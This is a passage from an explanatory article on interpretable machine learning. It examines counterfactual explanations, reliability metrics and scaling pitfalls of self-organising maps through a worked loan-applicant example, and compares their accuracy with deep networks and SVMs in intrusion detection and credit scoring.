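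Kauffmann and colleagues avoid the error by explaining a cluster through comparison with its rivals. They point out that prototypes do not reveal which features made them prototypical. The difference in squared distance follows the same principle, and it depends on which side of the midpoint between the two prototypes each feature falls. The midpoint is 0.50 for debt and 0.25 for savings. The applicant's debt is well on the "refuse" side, and the savings are just on the "grant" side.

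### The smallest change that would win the loan

The same comparison gives an exact counterfactual. With only these two prototypes, the decision rule is linear:

score = 0.8 × debt − 0.6 × savings − 0.25

A positive score means refusal, and the applicant scores 0.64 − 0.18 − 0.25 = 0.21. The shortest way to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, in the direction given by the weights. Here the weights (0, 0.8, −0.6) have a length of exactly 1, so the distance to the boundary is also 0.21. The nearest counterfactual is

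(0.50, 0.80, 0.30) − 0.21 × (0, 0.8, −0.6) = (0.50, 0.632, 0.426)

The two prototypes tie at that point, so the applicant would need to go slightly further. The lender could suggest reducing debt from 0.80 to just under 0.63 and raising savings from 0.30 to 0.43.

The suggested change can depend on how "nearest" is defined. Under the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the separate changes, the combined step has a length of 0.168 + 0.126 = 0.294. Cutting debt alone to about 0.54 has a length of 0.263, so it becomes the better suggestion. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, used the Manhattan distance in their experiments because it tends to produce explanations with few changes.

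### Which features guarantee the refusal?

Debt of 0.80 alone is not a sufficient reason for refusal here, because someone with the same debt and savings above 0.65 would get the loan. Savings of 0.30 alone are not sufficient either, because someone with the same savings and debt below about 0.54 would get it. Together, the two values fix the score at 0.21, regardless of years in work. They therefore form the minimal sufficient reason, meaning that both are needed for it to be sufficient.

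Savings are part of this sufficient reason, even though they count slightly in the applicant's favour, because fixing them rules out the higher savings that would have reversed the decision. A lender who treated attributions and sufficient reasons as interchangeable could therefore mislead the applicant.

Both the counterfactual and the sufficient reason are faithful to the map because they follow from its decision rule without approximation. This is possible because the borders between prototypes are flat, and it does not depend on competitive training. Artelt and Hammer note that the training method is irrelevant once the prototypes are in place.

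### What changes with many prototypes?

Adding a prototype can invalidate a counterfactual. Suppose the map has a third node, also labelled "refuse", with the prototype (0.50, 0.60, 0.50). The applicant still maps to the first node, and the closeness scores and the comparison with the nearest "grant" prototype stay the same. But the old counterfactual, (0.50, 0.632, 0.426), is now closest to the third node, so it also leads to refusal.

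The new nearest counterfactual is about (0.50, 0.512, 0.265), at a distance of 0.29. It lowers the applicant's savings as well as debt, which is mathematically correct but poor advice. If the lender rules out any fall in savings, the nearest counterfactual has a debt of 0.50 and unchanged savings, at a distance of 0.30.

The sufficient reason becomes shorter. At a debt of 0.80, the third prototype is closer than the "grant" prototype whatever the applicant's savings, so debt alone now guarantees refusal. Nobody could learn this from the winning prototype alone, because it depends on where the other prototypes lie.

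For a full map, Artelt and Hammer solve a separate problem for each prototype with the desired label. Each solution is the smallest change that brings the applicant closer to that prototype than to any with a different label, and they keep the smallest of these changes. A 10 × 10 map with 40 "grant" nodes and 60 "refuse" nodes would need 40 small problems, each with 60 linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly and exactly.

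They tested the method on LVQ models with three prototypes per class. For generalised LVQ on breast cancer data, the average change to the input was 1.96, compared with 3.26 and 3.28 for two general-purpose search methods. Across all the tests, the new method was between 1.5 and 158 times faster. For stability, they first compressed the breast cancer data to five combined features and a set of digit images to ten. They explain that a tiny change in the original features may be enough to alter the class, which makes the nearest counterfactual a poor explanation.

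Realistic changes are harder to guarantee, because each constraint rules out only the kind of unrealistic result it describes. In one of Artelt and Hammer's examples, the model classes a house with 1,120 square feet on the first floor and 468 on the second as worth at least $160,000. The nearest counterfactual in the cheaper class had 366 square feet on the first floor and 1,824 on the second. After they required the second floor to be no larger than the first, both floors came to 1,454 square feet. These proportions are more sensible, but the living area had risen from 1,588 to 3,125 square feet, so the cheaper house was almost twice as big.

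The method extends to models that abstain. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022) uses counterfactuals to explain abstentions. In tests where the relevant features were known, the explanations generally seemed to identify them. According to the paper, a user study is still needed to find out whether such explanations help people.

To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all the features and try dropping them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether any applicant with the remaining values could reach a "grant" node. For 34 features and 40 such nodes, this takes at most 1,360 small linear problems. Barceló and colleagues prove that the approach runs in polynomial time with ordinary distances, so the work grows manageably with the size of the map. Their results apply directly to a labelled map, with prototypes in place of past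 cases.

The reason found this way may not be the shortest. In an example from Barceló and colleagues with three yes-or-no features, the first two together form a minimal sufficient reason, but the third is sufficient by itself. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, they computed explanations for data with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes.

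If each prototype learns its own feature weights, the borders curve, and finding the nearest counterfactual becomes a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. Artelt and Hammer use an approximation for these models, so a lender could no longer be sure that the suggested change was the smallest.

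## When does a map mislead its reader?

The counterfactuals and sufficient reasons in the lender's example come from distances across all the features. Someone looking at the grid assumes that nearby nodes hold similar applicants and distant nodes hold different ones. The decision doesn't use grid positions, so a map can classify well and still mislead its reader about which applicants are alike.

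### Too many neighbours for a flat grid

Suppose there are eight types of applicant, with either 0.3 or 0.9 for each of years in work, debt and savings. Each type has three close relatives that differ from it in a single feature, which makes twelve pairs of relatives. A map with two rows of four nodes has a place for every type, but only ten pairs of nodes are side by side. At least two pairs of relatives must therefore end up apart, as in this arrangement:

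| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: 0.3 for years in work | Low debt, low savings | High debt, low savings | High debt, high savings | Low debt, high savings |
| Row 2: 0.9 for years in work | Low debt, low savings | High debt, low savings | High debt, high savings | Low debt, high savings |

In each row, the types in columns 1 and 4 differ only in savings, by 0.60, yet they sit at opposite ends of the map. The types in columns 1 and 3 are closer on the map but differ by 0.85.

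Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, write that a map with fewer dimensions than its data keeps only the more important similarities. How much is lost depends on how many independent ways the cases vary, which may be far fewer than the number of features. De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen (2002), in *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps*, compared points scattered through three-dimensional space with points on a curved, horseshoe-shaped surface. Both sets had three coordinates, but the map kept neighbours together more dependably on the surface, which is really two-dimensional. A lender with 34 features that rise and fall together might therefore get a better map than one with three unrelated features.

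Training can also twist a map. *The Parameter-Less Self-Organizing Map algorithm* (2007) describes an experiment in which an ordinary 20 × 20 map became severely twisted when trained on data bunched around a central value. Changing how long the radius took to shrink did not help, and the twist disappeared completely only when the grid was reduced to 7 × 7.

### Two scores and their blind spots

Quantisation error is the average distance between a case and its best-matching prototype:

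QE = (1/*N*) Σ ‖**x**ᵢ − **w**₍best for *i*₎‖

Topographic error is the share of cases whose best and second-best nodes are not neighbours on the grid:

TE = (1/*N*) Σ *u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is 1 if the two nodes are not neighbours and 0 if they are

Here are both for four applicants on the eight-node map.

| Years, debt, savings | Best node | Distance | Second-best node | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.80, 0.30 | Row 1, column 2 | 0.22 | Row 2, column 2 | 0 |
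| 0.30, 0.30, 0.50 | Row 1, column 1 | 0.20 | Row 1, column 4 | 1 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 | Row 2, column 3 | 0.10 | Row 2, column 2 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 | Row 2, column 1 | 0.20 | Row 2, column 2 | 0 |

The quantisation error is 0.18 and the topographic error is 25%. The second applicant falls between two types that the map has pulled apart.

Quantisation error does not measure the quality of a map's layout, since shuffling the nodes would leave the error unchanged. The error also falls as the map grows, and reaches zero if every past applicant has a node, so a low value may mean that the map has overfitted its data, as *Application of Visual Clustering Properties of Self Organizing Map* (2012) warns. It does not indicate a natural size for the map either. Amos (2026), in *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps*, trained maps of about 30 million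 medical articles with up to 1,048,576 nodes, and the error on unseen articles fell smoothly as the number of nodes increased.

Topographic error has the opposite weakness. A map with two nodes always scores a perfect zero, because the best and second-best nodes are always neighbours. Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020) illustrate the conflict in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*, using a single row of nodes fitted to a rectangular strip of data. A winding row stays close to the data but has a high topographic error. Straightening the row lowers that error but leaves much of the strip far from any node.

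They also describe a combined error, which is the squared distance to the best prototype plus the squared length of each step between prototypes on the path to the second-best node. It is 0.40 for the fourth applicant and 1.12 for the second, whose path crosses the whole map. None of these scores uses the labels, so a good result does not show that the map separates defaulters from repayers.

The choice of software can affect a map more than a user would expect. Berthier and colleagues trained 25 × 15 maps with several programs on the same 16,000 artificial cases with 300 features, using the same main settings. Quantisation error ranged only from 4.98 to 5.15, but topographic error was 6% with their own library and 76% with MiniSom, which they call the most widely adopted. MiniSom's topographic error was 32% with four features and 56% with 50. On the four-feature data, however, their library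 had a higher quantisation error than MiniSom, 0.23 against 0.15.

### Would the same neighbours appear again?

Both scores describe one finished map, so they don't show whether two applicants who are neighbours on it would be neighbours on another map of similar data. To find out, de Bodt and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new data sets from the original by picking cases at random, with repeats allowed, and trained a map on each from the same starting values. For every pair of cases, they counted how often the two landed within a given number of grid steps of each other.

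They then compared this share with chance. If a neighbourhood covers *v* of the map's *U* nodes, two cases placed at random fall within it with a probability of about *v*/*U*. On a 7 × 7 map, a neighbourhood made up of a node and the eight around it gives a probability of 9/49, or about 18%. A pair's closeness is significant if the number of times the pair falls within a neighbourhood would be unlikely under a binomial distribution with that probability. The test can also identify pairs that are significantly far apart.

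Their main example used seven economic and social indicators for 96 countries.

| Pair | Same node | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Ireland | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Greece and Italy | 0% | 58% | 87% |
| South Korea and Israel | 3% | 31% | 72% |
| Albania and Ivory Coast | 0% | 17% | 59% |
| Namibia and Uruguay | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Chance, ignoring the map's edges | 2% | 18% | 51% |

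Albania and Ivory Coast were neighbours on the maps about as often as expected by chance. An analyst with only one map might see them side by side and look for a reason that doesn't exist.

Within one step on the map, 82.4% of country pairs were significantly close or significantly apart. For sharing a node, the figure was 4.7%, no better than the 5% expected by chance. The test has little power there, because two countries rarely share a node by chance and 49 nodes are a lot for 96 countries. The result is still a concern for a labelled map, which classifies by node and may justify refusing an applicant by pointing to past applicants on the same node.

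The map of more than 4,000 abalone shells did worse. For most pairs, closeness was not significant at any of the distances tested, and a reader could not tell this from the finished grid. De Bodt and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of well-separated groups in the data.

De Bodt and colleagues found that the sample mattered much more than the starting values. *Cartes auto-organisées pour l'analyse exploratoire de données et la visualisation* also reports that the one-case-at-a-time algorithm is robust to its starting values, but that the batch version is extremely sensitive to them. Amos, however, got equally good batch maps from random and orderly starts. The initial radius may explain the difference. Amos began with a radius of half the map's width, and halving that radius made the maps with random starts worse but slightly improved those with orderly starts. A lender who reran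 batch training from an orderly start and got an identical map would learn nothing about how the map would change with another year's applicants.

Equally good maps can disagree about particular cases. Bourgeois, Cottrell and colleagues (2015), in *How to improve robustness in Kohonen maps and visualization in Factorial Analysis*, mapped 219 common words from eight medieval arithmetic manuscripts. The French words for "reason" and "to say" were far apart on one map and neighbours on another. Bourgeois and colleagues call words that keep changing neighbours "fickle" and treat them as a finding, because they seem to belong to the vocabulary that all the manuscripts share.

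### Why training gives no guarantee

A deep network's training lowers a loss, so two runs can at least be compared by how low they got. The natural candidate for a SOM is

cost = average over cases of Σⱼ *h*(*b*, *j*)‖**x** − **w**ⱼ‖²

where *b* is the winning node and *h* is the neighbourhood value. The trouble lies at the borders between nodes. Take three nodes in a row with debts of 0, 0.4 and 1.0, and let *h* be 1 for the winner, 0.5 for a node beside it and 0 otherwise. An applicant with a debt of 0.2 is equally far from the first two prototypes. If the first wins, the cost is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. If the second wins, the third prototype counts too, and the cost jumps to 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.38.

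When a prototype moves, its borders move too. If the data are continuous, the borders always sweep over some cases, which then change winner, as *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* explains. The training rule leaves out the resulting jumps in the cost function, so it doesn't follow that function's slope. K-means avoids the problem because only the winner counts, and a case on the border adds the same amount to the cost function whichever prototype wins. The SOM variant in *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* avoids it by choosing the winner differently.

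Erwin and colleagues calculated the average pull on each prototype and proved that the pulls cannot all come from any single energy function, even for one evenly spread feature and a single row of nodes. Each node has its own energy function, and lowering one can raise another.

A lender's records are finite, which helps a little. In *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm*, Cottrell, Fort and Pagès (2007) note that the cost above works locally for finite data and a fixed radius, although it has many breaks. They also report that a map on a square grid, trained on continuous two-dimensional data at a constant learning rate, can become ordered and then lose its order. Erwin and colleagues thought a strict proof of convergence unlikely for more than one dimension, but observed that maps are far more likely to move towards order than away from it. The missing function is therefore no evidence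 that a particular map is bad, but it means that the lender has to check the layout after training rather than assume it is good.

### Units that change the decision

Changing a feature's units can reverse a decision even on a finished map. Take the applicant with 0.50, 0.80 and 0.30 again, who is closer to the "refuse" prototype at (0.50, 0.70, 0.10) than to the "grant" prototype at (0.50, 0.30, 0.40). If the lender starts recording savings, the third feature, from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1 and converts the prototypes to match, the applicant becomes closer to "grant".

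| Savings scale | Squared distance to "refuse" | Squared distance to "grant" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | Refuse |
| 0 to 3 | 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37 | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | Grant |

The applicant gets the loan because the units changed. The component plane for savings would look the same except for the numbers on its colour key.

During training, a dominant feature can take over the layout. In *Analysis of Massive Heterogeneous Temporal-Spatial Data with 3D Self-Organizing Map* (2016), a three-dimensional grid was meant to have one layer for each period. Time varied so much more than the other features that the grid's longest side aligned with it, and the layers were lost. A feature that varies very little can disappear from the map. Cottrell and colleagues give a theorem under which a stable map stays stable when such features are added,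 with every prototype holding their average. Each such feature's component plane is then flat, even though applicants differ on it.

Giving all features equal variance, as Kohonen suggests, is also a choice of weights. If 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, a yes-or-no feature for bankruptcy has a standard deviation of about 0.1. After rescaling, "yes" and "no" are ten units apart, enough to outweigh almost everything else about a bankrupt applicant. The lender may want bankruptcy to count that much, but the weight comes from the rescaling and not from anyone's decision.

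The effects of irrelevant features add up. Suppose the lender adds 31 of them, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two prototypes have values of 0.4 and 0.6 on each. Differences of this size are likely if each prototype averages only about eight past applicants. One irrelevant feature shifts the comparison by about 0.12 either way, and 31 independent ones shift it by about 0.64. The original margin in favour of refusal was 0.21, so more than a third of applicants with the same work history, debt and savings would now get the loan.

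### Borders drawn by eye

A U-matrix compares only neighbouring nodes. Linke and Ziemer (2024) point out in *SOMson* that it therefore cannot show how similar two groups are if they don't touch. On the eight-node map, every gap between neighbours is 0.60, and the U-matrix does not show that the two ends of a row are just as close to each other.

The map doesn't show how many groups there are, either. If the gaps along a row of five nodes are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, a reader who counts gaps above 0.18 as borders sees three groups, while one who counts only gaps above 0.25 sees two. Bernard, von Landesberger and colleagues therefore leave the number of clusters to the user's judgement in *Multi-Scale Visual Quality Assessment for Cluster Analysis with Self-Organizing Maps*. Software that stretches its colours from the smallest gap to the largest will draw dark and light areas even when all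 the gaps are nearly equal.

Empty nodes can also mislead, because they often lie between groups and blend the two sides, making a sharp break in the data look gradual. They also take up space, so the area of a region is a poor guide to how many applicants belong there. On Amos's 256 × 256 maps, 10.7% of nodes were empty with one program and 17.4% with another, even though there were about 456 articles per node. *Initialization of Self-Organizing Maps* (2012) reports that starting a map from the plane of greatest variation can produce several empty nodes.

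### What the remedies cost

Repeated training is the most direct way to deal with unstable neighbours, but it replaces one picture with a hundred maps and a table of pairs. The 96 countries make 4,560 pairs, and 5,000 loan applicants would make about 12.5 million. A lender could realistically test the few past cases it wants to show an applicant, but it would still have to train all the maps.

Quality displays keep the single map and mark its faults. Bernard and colleagues colour each node by its error and draw a line between a case's best and second-best matching nodes when those nodes are far apart. Their example is easy to read with only six lines, but 5,000 applicants and a topographic error of 6% could produce up to 300. *Uncovering High-dimensional Structures of Projections from Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (Thrun and Ultsch, 2020) instead draws a landscape in which mountains separate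 points that only look close. The landscape can also show that the data have no groups, as it did for an artificial data set shaped like a golf ball.

Learned weights can reduce the influence of irrelevant features. Guérin and colleagues describe a method that uses an ordinary map to work out which inputs matter, then trains a weighted map that is more accurate on both artificial and real data. The weights make explicit how much each feature counts, but readers must keep them in mind when interpreting the map. The winning prototype may look less like the applicant than its rival does, because the features on which it differs have little weight.

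Larger maps can show more detail. Thrun and Ultsch recommend more than 4,000 nodes, with opposite edges joined so that no node lies on a border. At that size, single nodes no longer represent groups of applicants, which appear only in the U-matrix. Labelling such a map reliably would take more than 200,000 past applicants, based on Kohonen's rough guide of 50 cases per node. The joined map also has to be cut somewhere for display, so the software first shows every region four times.

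A third grid dimension would solve the problem in the eight-type example, since a 2 × 2 × 2 grid keeps all twelve pairs of relatives together. But Guérin and colleagues note that three-dimensional maps are harder to read and usually need special viewing tools. A fourth independent feature would also bring the problem back.

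## How accurate are maps beside deep networks and support vector machines?

The smallest maps are the easiest to read, but the most accurate ones tend to be larger or more elaborate. The clearest evidence comes from intrusion detection, because one research group tested several kinds of map on the same data.

### Three kinds of map for detecting attacks

In their 2023 paper, Ables and colleagues trained a plain 18 × 18 map, a growing map and a hierarchy of growing maps on two benchmarks, NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017. They compared the results with published figures for eight deep-learning systems. Recall is the share of attacks that a model detects.

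| Model | NSL-KDD: accuracy | Recall | Maps | CIC-IDS-2017: accuracy | Recall | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SOM | 90.9% | 83.3% | 1 | 79.4% | 42.0% | 1 |
| Growing map | 96.7% | 96.5% | 1 | 94.6% | 90.0% | 1 |
| Hierarchy | 98.2% | 98.3% | 7,288 | 96.7% | 94.5% | 16,894 |
| Pruned hierarchy | 98.0% | 97.8% | 574 | 95.7% | 92.7% | 119 |
| Deep learning, from other papers | 95.0–99.8% | 97.4–99.3% where given | – | 97.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.7% | – |

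Ables and colleagues say that using maps lowers accuracy by 1–3%, a figure that applies to the hierarchical maps. The plain map is 8.9 points behind the best network on NSL-KDD and 20.2 points behind on CIC-IDS-2017, while the growing map is 3.1 and 5.0 points behind.

Even a loss of 3 points matters when accuracy is close to 100%. On CIC-IDS-2017, the full hierarchy misclassifies 3.3% of records and the best networks 0.4%, so the hierarchy makes about eight times as many errors. It also raises a false alarm on 2.8% of harmless records, compared with 0.5% for one of those networks, which is 28,000 false alarms per million harmless records instead of 5,000.

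The plain map's accuracy of 79.4% is about what a program would achieve by calling every record harmless, since the results for the other maps imply that about a fifth of the test records were attacks. The plain map's error figures are also inconsistent. A recall of 42.0% means that it missed 58% of attacks, but Ables and colleagues give its miss rate as 23.0%. The low accuracy is probably not a one-off result, since a plain map also reached only 80% on this benchmark in their 2022 paper. They wrote in that paper that more complex derivatives could be more accurate but would need further research to make them explainable.

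Part of the hierarchies' advantage comes from using more features. The plain and growing maps used seven selected features on NSL-KDD and 17 on CIC-IDS-2017, while the hierarchies used every feature. When Ables and colleagues gave the hierarchy only the selected features, its accuracy on NSL-KDD fell to 96.2%, slightly below the single growing map. On CIC-IDS-2017 it scored 96.0%, 1.4 points above the growing map. Extra features did not help the growing map. The most accurate version also gives an analyst the most to read, because it has thousands of maps and includes every feature in each prototype.

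Pruning makes the hierarchy much smaller. Working from the bottom up, the algorithm removes a branch if

branch's error rate + penalty ≥ error rate of its best single leaf

The penalty rises with the branch's depth and size and falls with the number of training cases that reach it. A branch with an error rate of 2% and a penalty of 4% would be removed if its best leaf had an error rate of 5%. On CIC-IDS-2017, the remaining 119 maps together have at least 476 prototypes, not many more than the plain map's 324. But each of those prototypes has about 80 features, so the maps hold at least 38,000 numbers, compared with about 5,500 in the plain map.

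The comparison with deep networks is less reliable than the comparison among maps. The networks' figures come from papers that selected different features or did no feature selection, so differences in accuracy could partly reflect how the data was prepared. The comparison includes no SVM. It also omits a growing map from 2019 that exceeded 99% accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017, which Ables and colleagues cite in their review of earlier work. If that result held under the same conditions, a single map could come close to the best networks without a hierarchy.

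### Credit scoring on the same applicants

*A Comprehensible SOM-Based Scoring System* (Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen, 2005) made a fairer comparison. It used two sets of records, covering 3,123 and 7,190 customers of a large financial institution in the Benelux countries, with 27 features per customer. It kept the same split into training and test cases as an earlier benchmark that had tested many classifiers on these records. Its map had only 24 nodes, each labelled by majority vote.

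| Model | First data set: accuracy | Bad payers caught | Second data set: accuracy | Bad payers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everyone a good payer | about 67% | 0% | about 70% | 0% |
| 24-node SOM | 71.0% | 44.6% | 69.7% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 68.9% | 52.6% | 69.8% | 43.0% |
| SOM with small neural networks on weak nodes | 71.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% | 26.8% |
| Best model in the earlier benchmark | 73.1% (RBF SVM) | 52.6% | 75.1% (neural network) | 48.1% |

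On the first data set, the map was 2.1 points less accurate than the SVM and more accurate than the decision tree. On the second, 23 of the map's 24 nodes were labelled "good", so it could hardly distinguish good payers from bad. Accuracy alone does not show this, because the decision tree had almost the same accuracy but caught 43% of the bad payers.

A larger map might have done better on the second data set. Each node had about 200 training cases on average, and the map could have had about 96 nodes under Kohonen's rough guide of 50 cases per node. Huysmans and colleagues did not study the effect of map size in detail. The comparison also slightly favours the benchmark models, because it uses whichever of them did best on each data set.

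How the map's nodes were labelled affected accuracy more than whether a map or an SVM was used. When Huysmans and colleagues gave each node the label of the single closest training case, accuracy on the first data set fell to 57.5%, well below the accuracy of classifying everyone as a good payer.

They also added a neural network's prediction to the map's inputs as an extra feature. The more weight they gave this feature, the more closely the map's decisions followed the network's. A map like this can be accurate, but much of its accuracy comes from the network, and the map does not show how the network reached its predictions.

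### Other comparisons on tables of numbers

*Applying self-organizing maps to nonresonant searches* (Tikhe, Kirutheeka and Dube, 2026) compared maps with a deep network on simulated particle collisions. Each collision had eight features, and the task was to identify which of three possible masses a hypothetical particle had. The network's AUC was between 0.944 and 0.973, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Four versions of the map scored between 0.776 and 0.933.

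The network was also much smaller, with 988 stored numbers. A 40 × 40 map with eight features has 12,800, and a 100 × 100 map has 80,000, though the map's numbers are easier to read.

The test somewhat favoured the network, because Tikhe and colleagues trained the network on ordinary background collisions as well as the three masses, but left the background out of the map's training and used it only to score regions of the finished map. The gap was smaller when they combined evidence from ten collisions at a time. The network identified the mass in 99 or 100 of 100 trials, and the maps did so in 91 to 100. A lender usually decides on one applicant at a time, so the results for single collisions are more relevant.

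The benchmark by Creux and colleagues includes SVMs and neural networks, and tests how well models learn when only some training cases have labels. The figures below are accuracies averaged over different shares of labelled cases. SuSi is the closest to an ordinary labelled map because it trains a map without labels and attaches them afterwards. Batch SS-SOM is a growing map that uses labels during training.

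| Model | Artificial data | Heart monitoring | Radar | Iris flowers | Breast lumps | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 96.6% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 84.8% |
| Neural network | 95.0% | 98.8% | 83.2% | 94.8% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| SuSi | 91.0% | 92.7% | 80.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% | – |
| Batch SS-SOM | 92.5% | 98.1% | 85.6% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 68.6% |
| A3SOM | 96.7% | 98.9% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

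On the five tables of numbers, SuSi is 4 to 11 points behind the SVM, and Batch SS-SOM is 1 to 5 points behind. This suggests that using labels during training helps. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, and SuSi's developers focused on predicting quantities rather than classes. Huysmans and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research on bankruptcy, where a map labelled after training did clearly worse than LVQ, but one that learned a bankruptcy value for each node during training did much better.

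A3SOM has the highest average in every column, but it adds network layers to the map and trains the whole system by gradient descent, so its results don't show how accurate maps are on their own. Its lead over the SVM on tabular data is at most 2.2 points. Such a small difference is hard to interpret because Creux and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the same validation cases.

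*SOMTreeNet* (2025) describes a tree in which every branching point is a map of four nodes. When more than a set number of cases reach a node, the method trains another map beneath it. Accuracy on six tabular datasets ranged from 82.0% for heart arrhythmia to 98.3% for finished games of noughts and crosses. The SVM figures used for comparison come from another study, so this benchmark has the same weakness as the intrusion-detection comparison. The tree was also fairly large, with about 650 maps, or some 2,600 prototypes, for 70,692 health records with 21 features.

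### Images and text

An ordinary map is poorly suited to images because it compares them pixel by pixel. Suppose a white image has a vertical black line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with black stored as 1 and white as 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels change from black to white and 20 from white to black, so the squared distance between the shifted image and the original is 40. The squared distance between the shifted image and a blank one is only 20. A map that stored the original line and the blank image as prototypes would therefore match the shifted line to the blank. Deep networks learn intermediate features that can tolerate such shifts.

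The results on handwritten digits in the benchmark by Creux and colleagues fit this explanation. Batch SS-SOM averaged 68.6% and the neural network 96.9%. They left out SuSi because it took too long. The SVM scored 84.8%, but a fully labelled SVM might score differently, because this one used its own predictions as training labels where real ones were missing.

*SOMTreeNet* reports the opposite result on medical images, with 96.4% accuracy on chest X-rays and 97.7% on skin lesions, ahead of a convolutional network. However, the collections held only 612 X-rays and 300 skin images, and the convolutional network had just two convolutional layers and no previous training on other images. The result shows that the tree can do well on small collections, but it doesn't show whether the tree can match a strong image classifier.

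Chushig-Muzo and colleagues report that TabSOM, which turns tables into pictures for a deep network, came first or second on every data set when compared with twelve other such methods. This ranking does not measure how accurate a map would be by itself, because the deep network does the classifying.

For text, the falling quantisation error of Amos's maps of medical articles is not evidence that they would classify articles accurately.

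### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that models need not sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a lender's records. Rudin writes that deep networks and other complex models often do no better on such data than logistic regression or short lists of rules, if the data is well prepared.

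The best-known example comes from credit scoring. In 2018 the company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. Bellotti and Crook, who were not part of Rudin's group, found a similar result for credit cards, where their linear SVM did as well as their RBF model.

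In criminal justice, a program called CORELS produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

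Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

The theoretical case concerns the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report of a keynote by Rudin, gives one reason the set is often large: many outcomes are partly random. Suppose one in four applicants with identical records always turns out differently from the rest. No model could then be right more than 75% of the time in the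 long run, and many different models might come close. A complex model gains little here and may learn accidental patterns that do not recur.

A large Rashomon set makes a simple, accurate model likely but does not guarantee one, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory that still has to hold in practice. The reasoning about noise is also weaker when outcomes are nearly certain. In intrusion detection, the best reported accuracies are above 99%, so a simple model has to reproduce almost every distinction the best models make to match them.

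Finding the simple model can be difficult as well. CORELS minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but the general problem is computationally hard. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise, but argues that high-stakes decisions justify both.

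The evidence is weaker for images than for tables. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird, and are approximately as accurate as the networks they came from. The keynote's example was a simpler model for predicting breast cancer from mammograms, which performed nearly as well as the black box, according to INFORMS. The simpler model also showed that differences between the left and right breasts help to predict risk. However, "nearly as well" implies a small loss of accuracy, which could matter in cancer screening.

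### Does the argument apply to maps?

Rudin's argument carries over to prototype models in principle, because two prototypes can reproduce any linear rule. The lender's rule, for example, was

score = 2 × years in work − 3 × debt + 2 × savings + 0.5

A two-prototype model could have a "grant" prototype at (0.70, 0.40, 0.50) and a "refuse" prototype at (0.30, 1.00, 0.10). For every applicant, the squared distance to "refuse" minus the squared distance to "grant" is 0.4 times the linear model's score, so the two models always agree. The applicant with values of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.30 has a squared distance of 0.12 to "refuse" and 0.24 to "grant", and is refused by both models. If an accurate linear model exists for some credit data, so does an equally accurate two-prototype model.

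CORELS searches for a model that is both accurate and small. Ordinary SOM training is not designed to find such a model, because it places the prototypes without using the labels. LVQ uses the labels, as do Rudin's own prototype networks, so it is closer to what Rudin proposes.

Rudin also treats sparsity as a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, on the grounds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Huysmans and colleagues used a small map by SOM standards, but its 24 prototypes had 27 features each, which makes 648 numbers. Component planes can give a reader an overview, but three rules are much easier to check.

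The results so far partly fit the argument about noise. The plain map was 2.1 and 5.4 points behind the best models on the credit data, where those models were wrong about a quarter of the time. It was 8.9 and 20.2 points behind the best networks on the intrusion data, where those networks were almost always right. Two kinds of data are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as the network figures for intrusion detection come from different papers.

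Rudin suggests that a rule could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under such a rule, a lender could not justify a SOM just by showing that it was nearly as accurate as a deep network. A linear model or a short list of if-then rules might be as accurate as the network and easier to read than the SOM.

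## How faithful are explanations added to a black box afterwards?

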